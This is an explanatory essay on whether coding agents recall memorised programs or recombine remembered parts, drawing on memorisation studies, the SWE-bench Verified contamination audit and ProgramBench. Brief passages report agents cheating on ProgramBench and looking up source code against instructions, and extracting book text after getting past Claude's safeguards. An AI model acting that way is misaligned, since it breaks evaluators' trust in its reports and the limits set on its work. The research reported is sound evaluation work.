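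The agents also got much further later. In the version now in Anthropic's repository, the compiler uses its own assembler and linker by default for all four target architectures. According to the documentation, PostgreSQL built this way passes all 237 regression tests. Claude wrote the documentation, and a human note at the top warns that it may contain false claims. But if it is roughly accurate, the assembler was unfinished when antirez wrote about it, and his argument can't rest on Claude being unable to write one.

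antirez can still point out that Opus 4.6 did not produce a working assembler straight away, although its training data very probably included several. This is evidence against the idea that a model can reproduce any program it has seen. gmueckl had not claimed that much, and antirez accepts that models memorise texts that appear very often in their training data. In an early copy of the Hacker News discussion, he adds that an agent with access to GCC's source would finish such a project many times faster. If he is right, the weights give an agent far less access to GCC's code than the source would, but neither he nor Carlini compared an agent that had the source with one that didn't.

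## The view that agents assemble remembered parts and correct them with tests

antirez accepts that Claude drew on its training when it wrote the Z80 emulator. Most programming jobs, he writes, require "assembling different knowledge" that a model already possesses, and the result normally uses known techniques but is new code. The recombination view adds that the weights also supply likely designs, and that execution feedback exposes the mistakes.

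He also checked whether the emulator's code was new. He copied the project without its version history, opened fresh sessions of Claude Code and Codex, and told them that someone had probably stolen the code. The agents compared it with the major public Z80 emulators and found no evidence of copying. The only similarities were standard emulation patterns and details required by the Z80's design. The recombination view predicts this result. However, the reviewers were also language models, and they could spot a copied passage more easily than a borrowed design.

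### Retrieval with an outside checker

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who studies planning, gives the fullest account of how models remember. His paper *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) calls what language models do "universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns exactly the record it holds, a language model rebuilds an answer word by word. It therefore mixes parts of what it remembers, and isn't guaranteed to reproduce even an answer it saw in training.

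Kambhampati says planning requires both knowing the available actions and what each requires, and assembling them into a plan whose steps don't interfere with one another. He credits models with the first ability but not the second. His group gave GPT-4 problems from Blocks World, where the task is to restack blocks, and about 30% of its plans were correct. When they disguised the names of the actions and objects, its accuracy collapsed, while ordinary planning software was unaffected. The problems were otherwise the same, which suggests that GPT-4 had relied on familiar wording to retrieve its plans.

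As a remedy, Kambhampati and colleagues propose in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) that a model suggest plans and external software critics check them. If the critics never pass a bad plan, every plan they pass is correct, regardless of how the model produced it. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, reached 97% on one set of problems after up to 50 rounds with such a checker, for $2.48.

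A coding agent has much the same structure, with a compiler and tests as the critics. Kambhampati makes this comparison in a footnote, noting that interpreters can pinpoint syntax errors in generated code. But tests are weaker critics than a plan checker, because a program can pass them and still be wrong, as happened with Ark's patch to the shop program.

Kambhampati's evidence comes from models that are now several generations old, and part of his argument doesn't fit newer ones. In 2024 he held that models get worse when they criticise their own answers, because they report false errors and miss real ones. But in the experiment by Rinberg and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned only itself and then solved more than a third of the problems it had previously failed. Checkers remain one of his main subjects, and in July 2026 Kambhampati gave an invited talk titled *On the Role of Verifiers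 and Thinking Traces in Reasoning Models*.

### Recombination inside the model

François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles to test how well AI handles novelty, came to think that the model itself does some of the assembling. In *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (2023), he described a language model as a database of millions of small programs. These programs are learned transformations, such as rewriting a poem in the style of Shakespeare, rather than source code. In his account, the database is continuous, so a prompt can land between two stored programs and retrieve one that was never stored.

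By the end of 2024 he thought that this was not enough for a new problem. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he argued that a model also has to recombine its stored functions into a new program, and that OpenAI's o3 could do this while earlier models could not. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Every puzzle has a different rule. GPT-4o had scored 5%, and o3 scored 75.7% at the cheaper of two settings. OpenAI had trained o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles, so some of the gain may have come from practice with the format.

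Chollet considered it a weakness that o3 recombined ideas in written reasoning. A computer cannot run such reasoning, so nothing outside the models could show that a step was wrong. Coding agents largely avoid this problem because they write the combined ideas as code and run it.

His position in January 2026 comes close to defining the recombination view. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) write that AI can reliably automate a kind of task if the training data covers the necessary knowledge and the task provides feedback that a program can verify. They describe a harness that repeatedly refined the answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which raised its score on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

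They also said that machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" were science fiction. Their next benchmark has since tested part of that claim. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games with no stated rules or goal, and it compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number a first-time human player needs. The best leading model scored 0.51% at launch. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with a special test setup. Models can now adapt efficiently to small games, though that is still a long way from producing new paradigms.

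Some agents play these games by writing programs. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent that writes a Python model of the game's rules, checks it against everything observed so far, simplifies it and uses it to plan. The agent's knowledge of Python and planning methods can come from training, but it has to learn the rules of an unseen game by playing. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a similar harness with GPT-5.6 Sol. With the same weights, the model scored 95.35% on the public games using this harness and 13.33% in the standard evaluation.

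That difference overstates how much testing a program helps, because Zeng and colleagues reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. The standard harness also put the model at a disadvantage. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same model's score tripled once it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress its context when it filled up.

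### A cache with an unusual rule

Remembered parts can be correct separately but wrong when combined. Suppose a user wants a cache, a store for results that a program may need again, with room for three entries. When the cache is full, a new entry must replace the one that the program has read least often. If several entries tie, it must replace the newest of them. This tie rule is unusual because caches normally drop the oldest.

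The obvious basis is a hash table, which calculates each entry's storage position from its key so it can find the entry without a search. A model will also have learned a common method for caches that drop the least recently used entry, which is to store the new entry and then delete one if there are too many. This order is safe in such a cache because the new entry is always the most recently used.

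Under the user's rule, the same order breaks the cache. Suppose the cache holds A, B and C, and the program has read A twice but has never read B or C. When the program stores D, it ties with B and C at zero reads, and the cache deletes D because it is the newest of the three. The cache will delete every later entry in the same way.

A test that stores a fourth entry and reads it back would reveal the fault. The agent could then have the cache delete an entry before it stores the new one, which removes C and keeps D. But with that correction, storing a new value for B in the full cache deletes C, even though the cache needs no extra room. The cache should make room only when the key is new. A strong model might work all this out before running anything, while a weaker one might need to see both failures first.

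The remaining question is whether storing a new value for B resets its count of reads. The agent can't deduce the answer because the user didn't say.

| Part of the cache | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Hash table and a count of reads for each entry | Standard, from the weights |
| Storing first and deleting afterwards | Standard, but wrong for this rule |
| Deleting the newest of the least-read entries | New combination, from the user's request |
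| Making room first, and only for a new key | New combination, from reasoning or failed tests |
| Whether a new value resets the count | Only a test from the user, or the user's answer, can settle it |

If the agent writes its own tests, they will contain its guess about the count, and the cache will pass them. Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *Coding Agents with Environment Interaction*. They treat a task description as a lossy summary of the program the user has in mind, and bound how far an agent that revises its code after feedback falls short of the best program. One term in the bound depends on how ambiguous the description is, and feedback does not reduce it. In their experiments with three open models, feedback helped most on tasks with little ambiguity.

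### How large the parts are

The recombination view has a serious weakness: almost any result fits it. Its supporters can explain any success by saying the agent remembered the right parts, and any failure by saying it lacked a part or a good enough test. A "part" could also be a whole emulator, which would make the view the same as the decompression view. If parts can be single lines and there is no limit on corrections, the view describes all programming, including what people do.

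The view yields predictions only if it specifies how large the parts are and how often they fail to fit. Suppose a program has *N* lines and consists of parts of *s* lines, and each part independently has a probability *q* of clashing with the rest. The agent then has to correct about *qN*/*s* faults, and its first version works with probability (1 − *q*)^(*N*/*s*). For example, suppose a program has 1,200 lines, about the length of antirez's emulator, and *q* is 5%. With parts of 300 lines, roughly one program in five should have a fault, and 81% of first versions should work. With parts of 20 lines, programs should average three faults each, and only about 5% of first versions should work.

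Researchers can't determine the size of the parts from the number of bugs alone, because parts of 200 lines that clash half the time would also produce three bugs. They would have to measure the parts separately, for example by comparing an agent's functions with those in public programs. They could also check where the bugs occur. If the view is right, most should be where parts meet, as in the cache, and few should be inside a familiar part.

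When an agent corrects its code heavily, the tests may explain more about the program than the remembered parts do. Chollet has compared advanced agentic coding to machine learning, according to *Inspectable substrate, not supervision, defeats the blackbox problem*. Agents keep changing the code until it meets the specification and passes the tests, and people deploy the result without inspecting its logic. He expects the usual failures of machine learning to follow, including shortcuts that pass the tests but don't generalise. Lattner made a similar criticism of Claude's C compiler.

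### What each view predicts

The table gives a fairly strict version of each view's predictions. "Repeated later" means the same model gets the same task in a new session, without its earlier code or notes.

| Condition | Step-by-step view | Decompression view | Recombination view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can't run code | Any large program suffers badly, famous or not | A famous program comes out nearly intact | Familiar functions mostly work, but faults appear where they meet |
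| The programming language is unfamiliar | The agent learns it from documentation and errors, with more test runs | The agent fails, or translates a known program and keeps its structure | The algorithms are right from the start, and feedback corrects the syntax |
| The target is famous | Little advantage once the agent has a specification and tests | A large advantage over an equally hard but obscure program | Some advantage, because more of the parts and their usual arrangement are familiar |
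| The task is repeated later | Similar effort, with a design that depends on how testing goes | Nearly the same program, including its oddities | The same techniques in a different arrangement, with some different bugs |

None of the views predicts that the agent will do better when it repeats a task, because its weights have not changed and it has no notes from the first attempt. The views differ on how similar the programs from the two attempts should be. To test this, researchers would need many runs and a task that allows several good designs. Two Z80 emulators will have a lot in common however they were produced, because the processor determines so much of what they do.

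Famous programs often have better documentation and tests than obscure ones, which would help an agent whichever of the three views is correct. A fair comparison between famous and obscure targets would therefore give both equally good specifications and test suites, so that the main remaining difference is how often the programs appear in the training data.

How an agent fails when it can't run code should also help distinguish decompression from recombination. An agent that decompresses should make slips in an otherwise coherent program. If it recombines, many functions should pass tests on their own while the whole program fails.

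## How much code models store and can reproduce word for word

The strict version of the decompression view assumes that models store whole programs in their weights. Researchers can partly test this by trying to extract training text from a model. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) counts code as extractable if a model, given the *k* tokens before it, reproduces the code exactly while always choosing the most probable next token.

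### How researchers test for memorised text

The standard test gives the model 50 consecutive tokens from a training document and checks whether it reproduces the next 50, so the result is only a yes or a no. If researchers can see the model's probabilities, they can instead calculate how likely it is to produce those next 50 tokens when it samples.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) counts a passage as memorised if a model has at least a 0.1% chance of reproducing its 50 tokens word for word. To reach that threshold, the model must give the correct tokens an average probability of about 87%. Models evidently don't do this by luck on unfamiliar prose. The researchers tested books published after the models' training data ended, and in one of them, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations,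 even the most likely passage had a chance below one in a quadrillion.

Code is often more predictable than prose, so a model is more likely to reproduce it through luck or skill, without having memorised it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, point out that a model can correctly answer a sum it has never seen, so correct output doesn't prove memorisation. Likewise, a model that reproduces a standard loop or a list of imports may not have memorised it. This is why Meeus and colleagues compared each code model with an earlier version of it.

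The test can also miss memorised text. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) describes a filter that stops a model from outputting exact copies, much like GitHub Copilot's option to block suggestions that match public code. Even without anyone trying to evade the filter, models produced nearly identical text that it didn't block. Cooper and colleagues could extract more passages when they gave models openings of up to 800 tokens instead of 50, though many passages still couldn't be extracted. A failed extraction is therefore only weak evidence that the weights don't contain a text.

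### Why repetition matters

Later training on other text can largely undo the effect of a passage that occurs only once in the training data, but when a passage occurs in hundreds of files, each copy moves the model's weights in the same direction again.

Meeus and colleagues also counted similar functions in the training data of one of their models, OLMo-3-32B. Python functions that the model reproduced nearly word for word had 4.8 near-copies on average, compared with 0.2 for functions it did not reproduce. Functions whose behaviour it reproduced in different code had only 0.9 near-copies, but they had 83 counterparts that did much the same thing in different code, compared with 14 for functions it did not reproduce.

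These are correlations, but they suggest that copies of the same code help a model learn its exact text, while independently written versions help it learn the logic. A model could plausibly have learned what the public Z80 emulators have in common without being able to reproduce any of them word for word.

### Measurements on code and on books

Meeus and colleagues used the same comparison with earlier versions to measure near-verbatim reproduction. On one set of Python functions, OLMo-3-32B reproduced 1.6% nearly word for word. An earlier version, which had not yet been trained on that set, reproduced 1.2%. Only 0.5% of the functions were reproduced by the later version but not the earlier one. Across the four models and five programming languages, this share ranged from 0.3% to 1.0%.

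This comparison excludes lucky guesses, but also anything the earlier versions had already memorised. Those versions had trained on a great deal of code, so the total amount of memorised code may be higher. *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (2023) reports a much higher figure, 47%, for a code model with 16 billion parameters (weights), but the researchers had first selected samples that looked extractable, so the figure is a poor estimate for code in general.

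These studies tested short samples, not whole programs. For longer texts, the best evidence comes from books. Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 models with public weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of random passages from a large collection of books, similar to the rates for code, but almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Passages that it had at least a 50% chance of reproducing word for word covered 43% of the Harry Potter novel, but 0.12% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel. Given just the first few words of the Harry Potter novel, Llama produced nearly the whole book.

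Commercial models can do this too. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered 77% of the same novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from Grok 3 by asking for it. They recovered 96% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting past its safeguards, but only 4% from GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. They tried eleven copyrighted books, and most attempts yielded 10% of a book or less.

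The first Harry Potter novel has roughly 100,000 tokens, about ten times as many as antirez's Z80 emulator. Length alone therefore doesn't prevent a model from storing a program. How often the text appears in the training data matters more, and few programs appear as often as Harry Potter. The source code of Linux or GCC, which many people have copied into their own repositories, is more likely to be stored than any single Z80 emulator.

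### How much the weights can hold

Morris and colleagues measured the storage capacity of language models by training small ones on random sequences of tokens. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can get better at predicting them only by memorising them. The team increased the amount of data until the models memorised no more, then divided the maximum by the number of parameters, which gave about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits instead of 16 to represent each parameter raised capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

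At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could hold 3.6 trillion bits, or 450 gigabytes. Its training text would be far larger. Morris and colleagues mention a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 60 terabytes at four characters per token. They give the size as 7 terabytes, but that would be less than half a byte per token. Spread evenly over 15 trillion tokens, the 3.6 trillion bits would come to about a quarter of a bit per token.

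Some of the text would take up little space, because a model that has learned English and Python can predict much of it. But even if this reduced the text to a tenth of its size, the remaining 6 terabytes would be thirteen times what the weights can hold.

The figure of 450 gigabytes is a rough guide at best. Morris and colleagues list capacities only for models with fewer than 7 million parameters, so applying their result to a trillion is a huge extrapolation. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, with the lower figure from a study of invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per parameter when models had to memorise random labels. At that rate, a trillion parameters would hold 100 gigabytes.

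All of these estimates rule out a model that stores its entire training data word for word, but a large model would still have room for famous code such as GCC, LLVM and every public Z80 emulator. Ten million lines at 40 characters each take up 400 megabytes before compression, less than a thousandth of 450 gigabytes. Whether a model has stored this code depends on how training allocates its capacity. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised until their capacity was full. Given more data than they could hold, they memorised less and began to learn general patterns.

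### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

For software tasks, the most detailed evidence of memorisation in leading models concerns SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 public Python projects. Each task gives the agent a bug report or feature request and a copy of the project from before its developers dealt with the issue. The agent must change the code to pass hidden tests. The developers' solution, known as the gold patch, is public.

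OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the hidden tests required a new `edit_only` parameter that the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, and Django did add it in 4.1.

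OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the task's number, description, gold patch (the original fix) and tests. Over 15 turns, it tried to get each model to reveal details it had not supplied, and could change its approach after every reply. Another model judged how much new information about the task each reply contained. Replies that suggested strong contamination were checked further to make sure GPT-5 had not given too much away. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the published examples. All three models reproduced the original fix or specific details of the task text for some tasks.

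In another Django example, GPT-5 gave GPT-5.2 a task number and part of a sentence saying that something should not query the database when the username is `None`. GPT-5.2 named the right file and method and wrote the two lines that Django's developers had added, which end the login attempt if either the username or the password is `None`.

GPT-5.2 reproduced the wording of the gold patch but put the lines in the wrong place, although OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch. Django's developers inserted the lines after a step that looks for the username under an alternative field name. GPT-5.2 put them before that step, so Django would reject valid logins that use the alternative name. In this example of inexact storage, an agent would still have needed to run a test or read the file carefully to get a working fix.

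The example from Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker evidence of a memorised solution. Claude quoted several lines and a comment from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. But the fix had deleted those lines, and GPT-5's question had already described what the fix did. Claude may have memorised Astropy's old source code without having seen the fix.

Gemini's example is the most convincing, because GPT-5 gave it only a task number. Gemini answered with the substance of the bug report and the two changed lines, including their line numbers. The fix only changed the ending of two search patterns, but nobody could work that out from the task number alone.

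The audit also found a reason why memory would raise scores. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so an agent could pass only by guessing or remembering it. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* wrongly applies the 59.4% to the whole benchmark, which has 500 tasks. The article also suggests that OpenAI has a strategic motive for retiring the benchmark, since contamination can make competitors look better. However, OpenAI's own model was among those that had memorised solutions.

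OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model remembered. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated this for other models in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They revealed each task description bit by bit, and human experts checked whether a model supplied details that were still hidden. Every model showed some recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled part of the actual patch or tests on more than 18%. The 65% figure includes cases in which a model only named the right file or function, which a model that knows the project could sometimes have guessed.

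### Finding a bug without seeing the code

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) compared SWE-bench Verified with similar tasks that models were less likely to have memorised. The researchers gave models only a project's name and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed fixing. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. When the researchers left out issues that mentioned a file path or an import, o3 still got 70% right. On similar issues from other popular Python projects, it got 47% right.

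o3 also did worse on more recent issues from the same projects as the benchmark, with 50%. This suggests that it remembered particular tasks and didn't just know the projects well. But the newer issues may also have concerned code that had changed since o3's training.

In *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) ran a similar test on two Claude models and also asked them for every file the developers had edited. The table gives the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it saw only the issue text. BeetleBox and SWE-rebench are collections of comparable issues.

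| Source of the issues | Found every edited file | Found at least one |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65% | 73% |
| BeetleBox | 12% | 43% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17% | 35% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12% | 34% |

Prathifkumar and colleagues emphasise the results for finding every file, where the gap is largest. But that comparison is unfair if the fixes in the other collections involved more files, as the difference between the two columns suggests. The model was about twice as successful on SWE-bench Verified at finding at least one file, compared with five times as successful at finding every file. In the comparison with SWE-rebench issues from January 2025, most of this advantage disappeared when the model also got a list of the project's files. It then found at least one correct file for 84% of the SWE-bench issues and 87% of the SWE-rebench issues.

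Some of the remaining success may come from the issues themselves. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) found tasks in the original SWE-bench whose issue text or comments spelled out the solution. An agent could copy these solutions from its context instead of recalling them from training.

### Disguising a familiar project

Chen and colleagues tested how much agents depend on such memories when they can read and run the code. They disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified by consistently renaming files, classes and functions. They also reworded the issues, reordered definitions within files and rewrote the code near each bug without changing what it did. A human programmer new to the project would find the disguised version about as hard as the original, provided the new names made as much sense as the old ones.

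The four models tested scored between 6.0 and 14.4 percentage points lower. GPT-5.4-mini fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash from 72.8% to 66.8%. Changing the names lowered scores the most, while rewording the issues made little or no difference. The agents also took many more steps, and the two models whose steps the team analysed used more than 80% of the extra steps to explore the project. In one Django task, an agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, but submitted the same patch both times.

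This is good evidence that agents benefit from having seen these projects before. But the models kept 75% to 92% of their original scores, which would be surprising if most of their solutions were patches recalled word for word. The Django agent seems to have used its memory mainly to find its way around the codebase, as programmers who have worked on a project for years do.

Chen and colleagues also tried the disguise on 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini, to check that it didn't simply make tasks harder. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the disguise. This supports their interpretation, but the sample is small. On the older tasks, the disguise had reduced the model's successes by about a quarter. The same reduction here would be fewer than five tasks, and a drop that small could easily fail to show up by chance.

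### What a model can recite and what an agent uses

Extraction tests show what a model can reproduce when someone tries to make it do so, but agents at work usually get quite different prompts. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) found that replies to ordinary requests often contained snippets already on the internet. In the most extreme cases, nearly all of a reply matched existing text, often with snippets from several sources. Such replies fit the recombination view, though the parts being recombined are fairly small.

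The `edit_only` case is stronger evidence for agents in particular. GPT-5.2 was working on a task when, without being asked to remember anything, it brought up a fact about Django that was not explicitly in the task. But it recalled only the name of a parameter, which is much less than recalling the code that implements it.

An agent repairing a famous project may also unintentionally work under conditions close to those of an extraction test, because opening a file puts the original code just before the bug into its context. Liang and colleagues gave models the code that preceded each change in SWE-bench Verified. The share of tasks in which a model reproduced at least one changed block exactly ranged from 11.7% for o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus. A block can be very short, and the team didn't run this test on other benchmarks, so we can't tell how many of the matches were good guesses.

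Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test for recall in finished solutions. Claude estimated how likely it was that each patch came from memory, ignoring similarities that any competent solution would share. Anthropic then removed every problem flagged for any model and compared the scores on the rest. It concluded that memorisation did not explain the new model's improvement over earlier ones. The method is sensible, but it relies on recognisable text. It could miss cases where a model remembered the logic of a fix but wrote it differently, as it would have missed many of the functions in the study by Meeus and colleagues.

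An agent that writes a new emulator has less to prompt its memory, because there is no original file to continue. Searches for copied text in antirez's emulator and Claude's C compiler found none. However, these searches can't rule out that the weights contain such text, because companies also try to stop their models from reproducing it.

None of these extraction studies tested Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote both programs, so they don't show how much of any public emulator or compiler it could reproduce word for word.

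## Whether agents reproduce well-known programs when asked to rebuild them

Extraction tests use short passages. To test whether models store whole programs, researchers can ask an agent to rebuild a public program and then check how well the new version works. If the weights held complete programs, agents should easily rebuild famous ones, and the results should resemble the originals.

### Two hundred public programs

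In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild 200 open-source programs, ranging from small command-line tools to the database SQLite, the video converter FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter. The agent received the program's documentation and a compiled copy that it could run but not read. It had no internet access and could write its version in any programming language.

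The agent could run the original program on any input, so it could discover every behaviour that the tests check, but it never saw the tests. Another agent had written them beforehand with access to the source code. The median program had 770 tests. They compare the output, exit codes and files of the original and the new version, so the new version's internal design doesn't matter.

None of the nine models passed all the tests for any program. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests for six programs (3%). Opus 4.6, which wrote antirez's Z80 emulator and Carlini's C compiler, did so for five. The five models from Google and OpenAI didn't reach 95% on any program.

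The lack of a perfect score is weaker evidence against memorization than it seems. The median program has 8,635 lines, or about 86,000 tokens at ten tokens a line. A model that got each token right 99.9% of the time would still make about 86 errors, and any of them could cause a test to fail. The largest programs are also too long to reproduce in full. FFmpeg has about 486,000 lines, so a model would have to write about 225 tokens a second to finish within the six-hour limit on each run.

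Six hours is easily enough time to write a program of median size, though, and the agents submitted their work voluntarily in 98.1% of runs. An agent with a nearly complete copy of the original program in its weights should have passed most of the tests, and it could have found many of its mistakes by comparing its program with the original. But only 207 of the 1,800 runs passed at least 75% of the tests.

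All the models tended to do well on small utilities such as the file finder fzf and badly on FFmpeg and PHP, which are among the best-known programs in the collection. Size and complexity evidently mattered more than fame. Fame may still have helped somewhat, but testing that would require comparing famous and obscure programs of similar difficulty.

Snorkel AI (2026) notes that the ProgramBench team later reported agents cheating even with the internet blocked. Cheating could only have raised the scores, so it doesn't explain why they were low. Separately, Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access but told them not to cheat. A panel of nine AI judges flagged Claude Sonnet 4.6 for cheating on 36% of the tasks and Opus 4.6 on 21%, mostly for looking up source code. The judges often disagreed, so these percentages are rough. The lookups are slight evidence that the agents didn't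 already have the code in usable form.

### Requiring a different language

Yang and colleagues also ran a version of the benchmark that barred agents from using the original program's language. An agent that reproduces memorized source code should do worse under this rule. Scores fell noticeably for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but they rose by 4.2% for all three GPT models and stayed about the same for the other four models.

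The decompression view predicts the drop for Opus, but a capable agent may also choose the original language because it often suits the program well. The rise for the GPT models is harder to explain by recall. The researchers suggest that models are bad at choosing the language they will do best in, so the rule may have led some of them to a better one. Python's share of the runs rose from 36% to 51%.

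Half of the runs in the main experiment had already used a different language from the original, which also limited how much the rule could change. Python was the most common choice there too, although nearly all the originals are in Rust, Go, C or C++. An agent that could recite a program's source code would have little reason to write the program in Python, but the experiment can't rule out that agents translated code they remembered.

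### How the agents' code differed

The researchers compared the agents' code with the originals for the 207 runs that passed at least 75% of the tests. The agents' programs had a median of 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals, and three files instead of fifteen. They also had far fewer functions, which were usually longer. In successful runs, the median Opus 4.7 program had 39 functions, compared with 133 in the original, and the median GPT-5.4 program had 9, compared with 88.

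Some of the difference is unrelated to memory, because a program that fails up to a quarter of the tests may lack features, and Python usually needs fewer lines than C. The comparison covered the programs' size and layout but not their text, so the agents could have reproduced some passages. But the programs clearly don't copy the originals' organisation, which an agent recalling a stored program should have kept even when translating it into another language.

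Models differed greatly in how they wrote the code. GPT-5.4 typically wrote nearly all of it in a single turn, and in 39.5% of its runs it never changed an existing file. Such runs look much more like recall from training than step-by-step work. But GPT-5.4 never passed 95% of the tests for any program, so the code it wrote this way was not a working copy. Sonnet 4.6 wrote a median of 44% of its code in its largest single edit and modified existing files about 18 times per run. The Claude models also kept trying more inputs on the original program while they wrote.

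### Scores since May 2026

The first complete success came within a week. On 12 May, Lieret (2026), one of the benchmark's creators, announced that GPT-5.5 had passed every test for one program at two reasoning settings. It wrote one version in C and the other in Python, so at most one could have been a word-for-word copy of the original.

Later studies usually report the average share of tests passed. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5 averaged 58.0% in Codex and 71.5% in their own harness, which separates deciding what to do next from doing it. The model's weights were the same in both, so the 13.5-point difference came from how the harness organised and extended the work.

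*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, November 2026) reported results for newer models on 30 randomly chosen programs. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 79.5% of the tests when it worked alone and 84.2% with subagents, which are other agents that it can start and give parts of the job. The study didn't include GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra, the models with the high ARC-AGI-3 scores, so the best agents may now do better.

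The next table gives results for single agents on 16 hard programs. A comparison is a command that runs the original and the agent's program on the same input.

| Model | Tests passed | Average time before stopping | Median number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | 32 minutes | 15 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | 19 minutes | 7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | 67 minutes | 19 |

GPT-6 Sol is newer than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it checked its work less and scored no better. GPT-6.1 Sol worked more than three times as long as GPT-6 Sol and scored 18 points higher. With only three models, we can't tell whether the extra checking caused the improvement, since GPT-6.1 Sol may also program better or remember more.

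In one experiment, Lyu and colleagues kept the model the same but added an instruction to probe the original program thoroughly before writing any code. With the instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 75% of the tests for atlas, a tool for managing database structures, up from 47% without it. The instruction raised the average over the hard programs by 6.7 points but the median by only 1.3, so a few large gains account for much of the effect. It didn't clearly help the two newer models.

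Agents can therefore rebuild much more of these programs than they could in May, but they still rarely rebuild the hard ones completely. In nearly every run on a hard program, the agent failed more than 5% of the tests.

### Newer code that looks more like the original

Lyu and colleagues also let agents work for many hours on three hard programs. The table shows medians for the agents' code and for the original source code. It compares single agents with agents that used subagents at equal cost.

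| Who wrote the code | Tests passed | Lines of code | Functions | Files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone | 75.2% | 4,193 | 113 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with subagents | 77.7% | 11,418 | 443 | 20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol alone | 92.2% | 8,341 | 331 | 21 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol with subagents | 94.0% | 16,130 | 616 | 26 |
| The original developers | 100% | 27,030 | 1,671 | 99 |

Working alone, GPT-6.1 Sol passed 92% of the tests with less than a third of the original's lines and a fifth of its functions. Its code was closer in structure to the original than GPT-5.6 Sol's was, but this similarity can come from the way agents divide the work rather than from better recall. GPT-5.6 Sol's code also became closer in structure to the original when it used subagents, although its weights had not changed. The researchers had told the main agent to give each subagent its own part of the program, which leads to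 more files.

Some evidence suggests that familiarity helps with rebuilding. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) mention that agents now come close to the maximum score on Commit0-Lite, a benchmark of 16 public Python libraries. They think this is probably because the models were trained on those libraries. However, Commit0-Lite gives agents the file layout, the outline of each function and the tests, so even an agent with no memory of the libraries would find it much easier than ProgramBench.

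On ProgramBench, Samway and colleagues found that extra agents helped most before coding began, when they could explore what the original program did. A team that used extra agents only for this exploration scored as well as one that used them throughout, and cost half as much. If the lead agent could recall the program's behaviour in detail, the exploration should have helped much less.

### How JPlag compares programs

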